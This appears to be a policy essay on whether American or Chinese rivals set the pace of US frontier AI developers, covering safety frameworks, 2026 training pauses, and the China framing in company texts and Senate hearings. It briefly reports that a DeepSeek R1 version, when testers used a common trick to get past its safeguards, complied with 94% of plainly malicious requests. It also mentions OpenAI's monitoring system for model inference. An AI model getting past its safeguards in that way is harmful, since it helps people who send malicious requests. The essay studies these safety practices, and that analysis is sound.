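The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team is as careful as its lead allows. The second depends on the least careful competitor. If OpenAI and Google took every precaution but a Chinese developer with an equally capable model did not, this commitment would no longer apply. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, so these commitments are the minimum it promises.

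OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revision objected to this clause in particular.

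The clause has some logic, because a refusal from OpenAI protects fewer people if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. The promise to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and two companies that both kept it couldn't go on undercutting each other. It helps less against a developer that has made no such promise, because OpenAI could weaken its safeguards as that developer weakened its own, as long as OpenAI's stayed stronger and it judged that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was revising the framework, and its *Safety* news page lists no new version among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November.

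Neither company's rules distinguish between American and Chinese competitors. A Chinese open-weight model could meet OpenAI's conditions at least as easily as an American product, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. We can therefore tell from the clauses that rivals can affect a developer's safeguards, but not which rival has the most influence.

### Releases, shorter tests and pauses

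Release dates are weaker evidence. OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing looks like an attempt to upstage Google, but a company can pick a date for publicity without doing the work any faster. Shorter testing would be a stronger sign of hurry. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Even if those reports are right, a shorter review gains the same amount of time on every rival, so it can't show whether OpenAI was worried about Google or DeepSeek.

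In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to signs that its coming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it named no rival. Its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) it monitors, so safety work is taking resources that could have gone into speed.

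OpenAI paused although its closest competitor, Anthropic, didn't. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. American rivalry therefore doesn't always prevent a developer from waiting alone.

OpenAI may have paused simply because two weeks was short enough to do it little harm. Its framework had also committed it to pausing at the critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which calls this the company's first safety-driven pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, gave Axios another explanation, that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, competition for staff pushed the company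 to slow down, as Amodei's "race to the top" predicts. Freedman also expected "market pressures" to help decide how long such efforts last.

Anthropic announced a six-week delay on 30 November, which is longer than the one-month lead in the worked example. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". His condition refers to Anthropic's own progress and doesn't mention what OpenAI does. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Most of its research continues in the meantime, so Anthropic risks losing sales more than falling behind in research, which makes the delay easier to accept.

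The departures cited here give little evidence of what drives the pace. OpenAI lost several people with safety or ethics roles in 2026, and Axios names four, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Axios doesn't give their reasons, and people also leave for better jobs. Hyams quotes a statement by the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. That sentence doesn't mention competitors. Kaplan, who still worked at Anthropic when he spoke to *Time*, was much more direct about how competition affects a company's choices.

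### When a Chinese model catches up

The clearest case of a Chinese model affecting an American developer's schedule is DeepSeek's R1. About a week after its release in January 2025, Altman wrote on X that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning it would release them sooner. He didn't mention democracy or national security, and welcomed the Chinese competitor much as he might have welcomed an American one.

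It is harder to say what OpenAI brought forward. It released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but that release was already on its way before DeepSeek's R1 came out. Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1, that o3-mini would ship in a couple of weeks. Anyone who looked only at the release dates would probably credit DeepSeek with prompting it.

Amodei responded with an essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He did not announce a faster schedule at Anthropic, although the company could have sped up without saying so.

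American developers slowed down soon after two of Moonshot's Kimi models appeared. In July 2026, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Within weeks, OpenAI had paused some of its training. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Anthropic announced its delay the following month. These delays would be surprising if a close Chinese competitor were the main thing that made these companies hurry. But joint government tests in July had found K3 well behind in hacking ability, so the companies may not have felt very threatened. They might also have waited longer if Moonshot had been further behind.

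When he explained the August changes, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He treated progress elsewhere as a reason to improve security faster, but didn't say where he expected it to happen.

Developers have also told investors that a lead over other companies could last. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amodei later made a similar argument about the United States and China. Investors want to know which company will win, so the pitch deck is no better a guide to Anthropic's motives than his essays are. But it does show that Anthropic saw a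 race it could lose to other developers as well as one that America could lose to China.

On this evidence, American rivals probably do more than Chinese ones to set an American developer's pace from month to month. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, and its closest competitors at the time were American. Chinese progress has mostly led the same companies to ask Washington for export controls and protection against distillation, with Altman's promise after R1 as the main exception. The conclusion about pace is tentative because companies seldom publish the reasons for their schedules. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could learn more if their access extends to the meetings where executives decide when to train and release a model.

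## Whether the China framing crowds out study of company rivalry

If American rivals do more than Chinese ones to set an American developer's pace, developers who write about the dangers of racing should have a lot to say about each other. Critics argue that they talk about the race with China instead of analysing company rivalry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes a version of this argument. It describes an "arms-race logic" that makes any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic, like blocking the Apollo programme.

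### What would count as evidence

A paper that mentions China on every page may still discuss company rivalry. If it doesn't, the reason may be that company rivalry is irrelevant to its topic. A paper about smuggled chips, for example, doesn't need a passage on how OpenAI and Google compete for customers.

To show displacement in a text, a critic must establish that company rivalry bears on one of the author's claims, and that the author either omits it or blames its effects on China. An executive's statement that the company can't delay a model because of China meets both conditions if an American rival is closer behind. If the same executive asks Washington to hire more customs inspectors because Chinese companies smuggle chips, there is no displacement, even if the request mentions China many times.

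We still can't tell from a text that meets both conditions why the author left company rivalry out. The author may have been thinking about China or following a lawyer's advice. The company may also discuss the rivalry in another text a few months later.

### Five texts compared

The table asks the same questions of five texts by American developers, published between January 2025 and November 2026.

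| Text | Rival | Whose closeness threatens safety | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | The Chinese Communist Party; unnamed American "hyperscalers" as competitors for customers | China's, as a threat to America's lead more than to developers' caution | Relief from state laws, fair use, data centres, chip controls |
| "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", January 2025 | China's government | China's, as a military threat | Tighter chip controls |
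| The 2028 paper, May 2026 | The Chinese Communist Party and the developers under its control | Chinese developers', because it puts pressure on companies to release models faster | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation, exports of American AI |
| Amodei's September 2026 essay | Other frontier developers, and China | Both | Outside evaluators, joint limits on pace, talks with China, chip controls |
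| Amodei's November 2026 essay | Other frontier developers, and China | Both, with American developers closer | A federal law, waiting periods, Anthropic's own delay, chip controls |

OpenAI's submission, the text critics mention most, is a weaker example of this crowding out than it appears. Abiri quotes its argument that state AI laws could damage American competitiveness and national security. Those laws would bind OpenAI and its American rivals alike, so they would do little to change which American company wins. Whether or not the argument is sound, the relevant comparison is with a foreign competitor that the laws don't bind.

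Company rivalry matters more to OpenAI's request for a voluntary partnership with the government. A voluntary scheme works only if companies keep testing when a competitor stops, and OpenAI doesn't discuss whether they would. But Google asked for voluntary evaluations in the same consultation, hardly mentioned China, and didn't discuss the problem either. This suggests that a company can leave its rivalry with other companies out of a policy submission even when it says little about China.

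In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei mentions OpenAI's o1 model and xAI's Colossus cluster, but only to compare DeepSeek with them. He also gives a commercial reason why companies spend more on training every year. Smarter models are so valuable, he says, that "any cost gains are more than eaten up almost immediately". He treats this as a fact about the market and doesn't ask whether it makes companies careless, but he didn't have to, since his question is whether DeepSeek's success undermines the case for export controls. His one doubtful step is to treat the several American companies that he predicts will have millions of chips as a single side in a "unipolar" world. That is reasonable for military power, but companies with such powerful AI could also be racing each other.

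Amodei's two pacing essays don't fit the claim that the China framing crowds out company rivalry. In September he warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute. In November, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that a six-week delay was very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He added in brackets that they are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, so the comparison with American rivals makes his delay look like a larger sacrifice.

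### The neck-and-neck passage

Of the five, the 2028 paper contains the clearest case of the China framing crowding out study of company rivalry. Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, private companies in both countries will probably feel more pressure to release models quickly, "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures". It adds that governments could become reluctant to require responsible development, for fear of falling behind.

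Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued much the same in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the greatest risks would come from a tight race between democratic allies and authoritarian competitors, in which each side abandoned caution because it feared the other. He and Anthropic both describe a two-sided race with all the American companies on the same side.

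In Anthropic's reasoning, a company hurries because a competitor may release a similar model first and take its customers. An American competitor can do that at least as well as a Chinese one. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. If having close competitors creates pressure to skip precautions, most of the pressure on Anthropic should have come from other American companies.

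Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028 would still leave American developers under pressure from one another. In it, Chinese models are 12–24 months behind, and a few developers, all in the United States, lead the field. Anthropic doesn't say how far apart those developers are. If they are as close as Amodei says they are now, each would still have several competitors that could overtake it within months. The exports that Anthropic recommends would also give them a larger world market to compete for.

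Anthropic could defend the passage by pointing out that it wrote "more pressure". Chinese competitors could add to the pressure that American companies already put on each other, and Anthropic can describe the added pressure without describing the rest. This is a fair point, though the added pressure may be small. A company that already expects an American rival to overtake it in one month has little extra reason to hurry because a Chinese company might overtake it in three.

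Anthropic's claim about governments is easier to defend. If Congress made every American developer wait 60 days, none would fall behind another, but all would lose 60 days against China. Fear of a Chinese lead can therefore stop Congress from slowing American companies down, even when competition among them is the immediate cause of their haste. A larger lead over China would make it easier for Congress to slow them down.

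Anthropic argues for that room but doesn't say in the paper how Congress should use it. It recommends chip controls, exports and measures against distillation, none of which would make an American company test its models for longer. Because the paper is about competition between countries, it is unsurprising that most of it doesn't discuss rivalry between American companies. But this passage is about what makes companies neglect safety, so that rivalry is relevant, and Anthropic discusses only competition from China.

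The passage also conflates the effect of Chinese competition on American companies with the behaviour of Chinese companies themselves. Anthropic then reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. It also reports that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Those figures are a good reason to worry about what people could do with Chinese models, but they don't show that Chinese competition makes American companies less careful.

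This is a small omission in a long paper, and Anthropic had already published the missing part of the argument. In February 2026, three months earlier, it justified dropping its promise to pause by saying that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it didn't say which country they would be in. Anthropic evidently understood that any close competitor creates pressure, but when it wrote about national policy, it applied the point only to Chinese competitors.

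### What mention counts can show

*Transformer* counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, and the *Global Times* counted 12 in Amodei's September essay. These counts don't reliably compare how preoccupied each was with China, because the texts differ in length and the outlets may have counted different words.

Keyword searches would miss many references to both China and American competitors. In the opening of the September essay, where Amodei gives his reasons for slowing down and lists his three steps, he writes about "authoritarian powers" and "authoritarian governments" but never uses the word "China". A search for "China" would also miss many references in the 2028 paper, where Anthropic often writes "PRC labs" or "the CCP". American competitors are harder still to count, because a search for Microsoft or Google would miss OpenAI's complaints about unnamed "hyperscalers"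 and "legacy IT providers".

A count also gives each mention the same weight. In one of the September passages about China, as the *Global Times* quotes it, Amodei says his proposed measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In another, he says slowing AI down worldwide will require China's cooperation. He treats China as a competitor to hold back in the first passage and as a partner in the second.

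Readers also disagree about the essays' main subject. The *Global Times*, in its headline on the September essay, called Amodei's proposals "China-targeted AI curbs". Lotz (2026), covering the November essay for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, put the delay and the guardrails first and left China out of the headline and summary. The difference may partly reflect a change in Amodei's emphasis between the two essays, but a Chinese newspaper would also be more likely to lead with China.

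Counts would be more useful if someone compared texts of the same kind, included every term for both sets of rivals, and noted what the author said about each. The comparison of OpenAI's submission with Google's comes closest, but neither company discussed whether American rivalry makes developers less careful, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's emphasis on China displaced anything.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

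Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied what witnesses and senators told each other in six hearings on AI oversight held by a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The hearings produced about 15 hours of testimony and covered general rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

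Leach first sorted the witnesses by employer and the interest they represented, then did a thematic analysis, which involves labelling passages of text and grouping the labels into recurring ideas. Leach labelled statements of one to six lines, mostly about three, and kept notes on what the speakers took for granted about AI. Industry representatives were ten of the sixteen participants in one of the paper's counts, but the paper elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21.

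Senators adopted three ideas that came up frequently among industry witnesses. The first was that AI will bring tremendous benefits, which senators often repeated with less caution than the witnesses. Sam Altman said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer or solve climate change, but the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, later listed both among AI's productive uses. The second idea was that nobody can stop AI's development. An Nvidia executive said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

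Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies building AI are promoting the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting China's state-driven approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. Leach argues that talking this way makes it harder to criticize the companies.

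Company rivalry also came up in the hearings, when Blumenthal explained why he didn't expect a pause in AI development. He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules, in which "everybody's trying to get to the gold". Leach treats this remark as an example of the belief that AI is inevitable. Blumenthal saw that companies were racing one another, but fatalism, more than concern about China, kept him from asking whether Congress could change the race.

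According to Abiri, Amodei also argued at the same hearing that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". Senators had now heard this argument and the claim that companies wouldn't stop. Either would be enough to end a discussion of how Congress might slow the companies down, so it is hard to say how much of the neglect came from the China framing.

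Leach's study supports the claim that national competition was a common theme in the hearings, but it can't show whether that theme crowded out discussion of company rivalry. One researcher coded the hearings, guided by theories about how powerful groups shape what others want, and the paper gives representative quotations for each idea. It has no separate theme for rivalry among companies, so readers can't tell how often that rivalry came up or whether witnesses changed the subject to China. The hearings also ended before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition much more prominent in Washington.

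An older example fits the displacement claim better. According to Abiri, Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for his 2018 Senate testimony included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A breakup could have increased competition among American companies, but the prepared answer moved the subject to competition with China. These were only notes, though, and Facebook's dominance of social media in 2018 is rather different from a race to build AI.

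### Measuring a company's effect on its rivals

A developer that took its own part in the race seriously might try to measure how much it makes other developers hurry. Amodei admitted that leading speeds up the field but gave no estimate of how much. He also wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. To know that, the company must have some idea of how large its lead was and how much revenue or lead it lost with each decision, and it could publish those estimates.

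The missing number matters to Anthropic's whole strategy. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends the company with an example in which AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if another company in the race does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, halfway between the two figures, while dropping out gives 60%.

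This assumes that the other companies would be just as hasty without Anthropic. If they would slow down enough to raise their chance above 70%, Anthropic would do more good by leaving. If Anthropic had only a one-in-four chance of winning, the others would only have to improve from 60% to just over 65%. The percentages are illustrative, but the example shows that we can't tell whether Anthropic makes AI safer without knowing how much it speeds up the other companies.

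Lifland has estimated how long Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day waiting period would postpone dangerous capabilities. The estimate is a useful outside check on the company's promises, but it doesn't cover whether OpenAI or Google would speed up or slow down in response, which a study of Anthropic's influence would examine.

The best evidence would be in the companies' internal plans. Release dates alone can mislead, as OpenAI's o3-mini shows. A company could compare its schedule just before a rival's launch with its schedule a week later, and record any testing it shortened. It could do this for Chinese and American launches and publish the averages without revealing its plans. Measuring its effect on a rival would be harder because it can't see the rival's schedule. Outside evaluators with access to several companies might be able to measure this, if their agreements let them combine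 what they learn.

Academic researchers have studied competition among AI developers since at least 2013, so the China framing hasn't kept outsiders away from the subject. In September, Karpf called a race among a few companies for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". These writers can explain why companies might rush, but they have much less evidence about how much, and economists who model the race usually have to assume the strength of the competition. More data from developers would help them whether or not executives talked about China.

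### Other reasons for leaving company rivalry out

The audience explains much of the emphasis on China. The White House had asked OpenAI how to preserve American dominance in AI, and companies that want favours from an administration usually answer the question it asks. Chhabra (2025) told senators that AI companies had a responsibility to put national security first, but he was testifying about China before a foreign relations subcommittee and had little reason to discuss Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei recalled that export controls and transparency laws had felt like the most that was possible, which suggests that Anthropic wrote about the policies it thought Washington might adopt.

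Anthropic's own texts fit this explanation. The company wrote about competitors in general when justifying its safety policy, about China when advising the government, and about both when Amodei called on the industry to slow down. But the audience can't explain everything. The Judiciary subcommittee that heard Amodei in 2023 was considering how to regulate American companies, and he still brought up foreign adversaries. Anthropic itself also chose the subject of the 2028 paper.

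Competition law is a more specific reason for caution, because a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same could look like an invitation to make an illegal agreement. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a *Washington Monthly* article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. If companies can hold useful talks under existing law, competition law is a weaker excuse for silence than they suggest.

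The law also restricts joint plans much more than a company's description of its own behaviour. An executive can write that competition has shortened testing without proposing a deal with anyone. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic asks the government to help American developers share technical information about distillation. Its lawyers evidently let it propose some cooperation among rivals to stop Chinese companies from copying them, so it is hard to believe they would have objected to a sentence saying that American companies also put pressure on each other.

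Commercial secrecy explains missing numbers better than it explains missing arguments. A developer won't want competitors to know that a model is six weeks late, and a company preparing to sell shares won't want to tell investors that its lead may last only two months. But the argument that close American competitors can make each other less careful would reveal no trade secrets.

The remaining possibility is that people like Amodei write about China because they think a Chinese lead would be worse than anything an American rival might do. Someone who believes this could accept that OpenAI affects Anthropic's schedule more than China does and still spend most of an essay on China. RogerDearnaley suggests that developers became more willing to slow down once better defences against distillation made Chinese companies fall behind. If so, developers should write more about their own rivalry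 when China looks further behind. The timing supports this only weakly, since Amodei published his November essay less than four weeks after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched a leading American model within two months.

Amodei's belief about China may well be sincere, and he has held it for years. It would justify paying more attention to Beijing than to OpenAI when discussing who should have the most powerful AI. But it doesn't explain why a company might release a model before finishing its safety tests, which is the narrower question in the neck-and-neck passage. A company can misjudge which rival is making it hurry even if it's right about which one it would least like to lose to.
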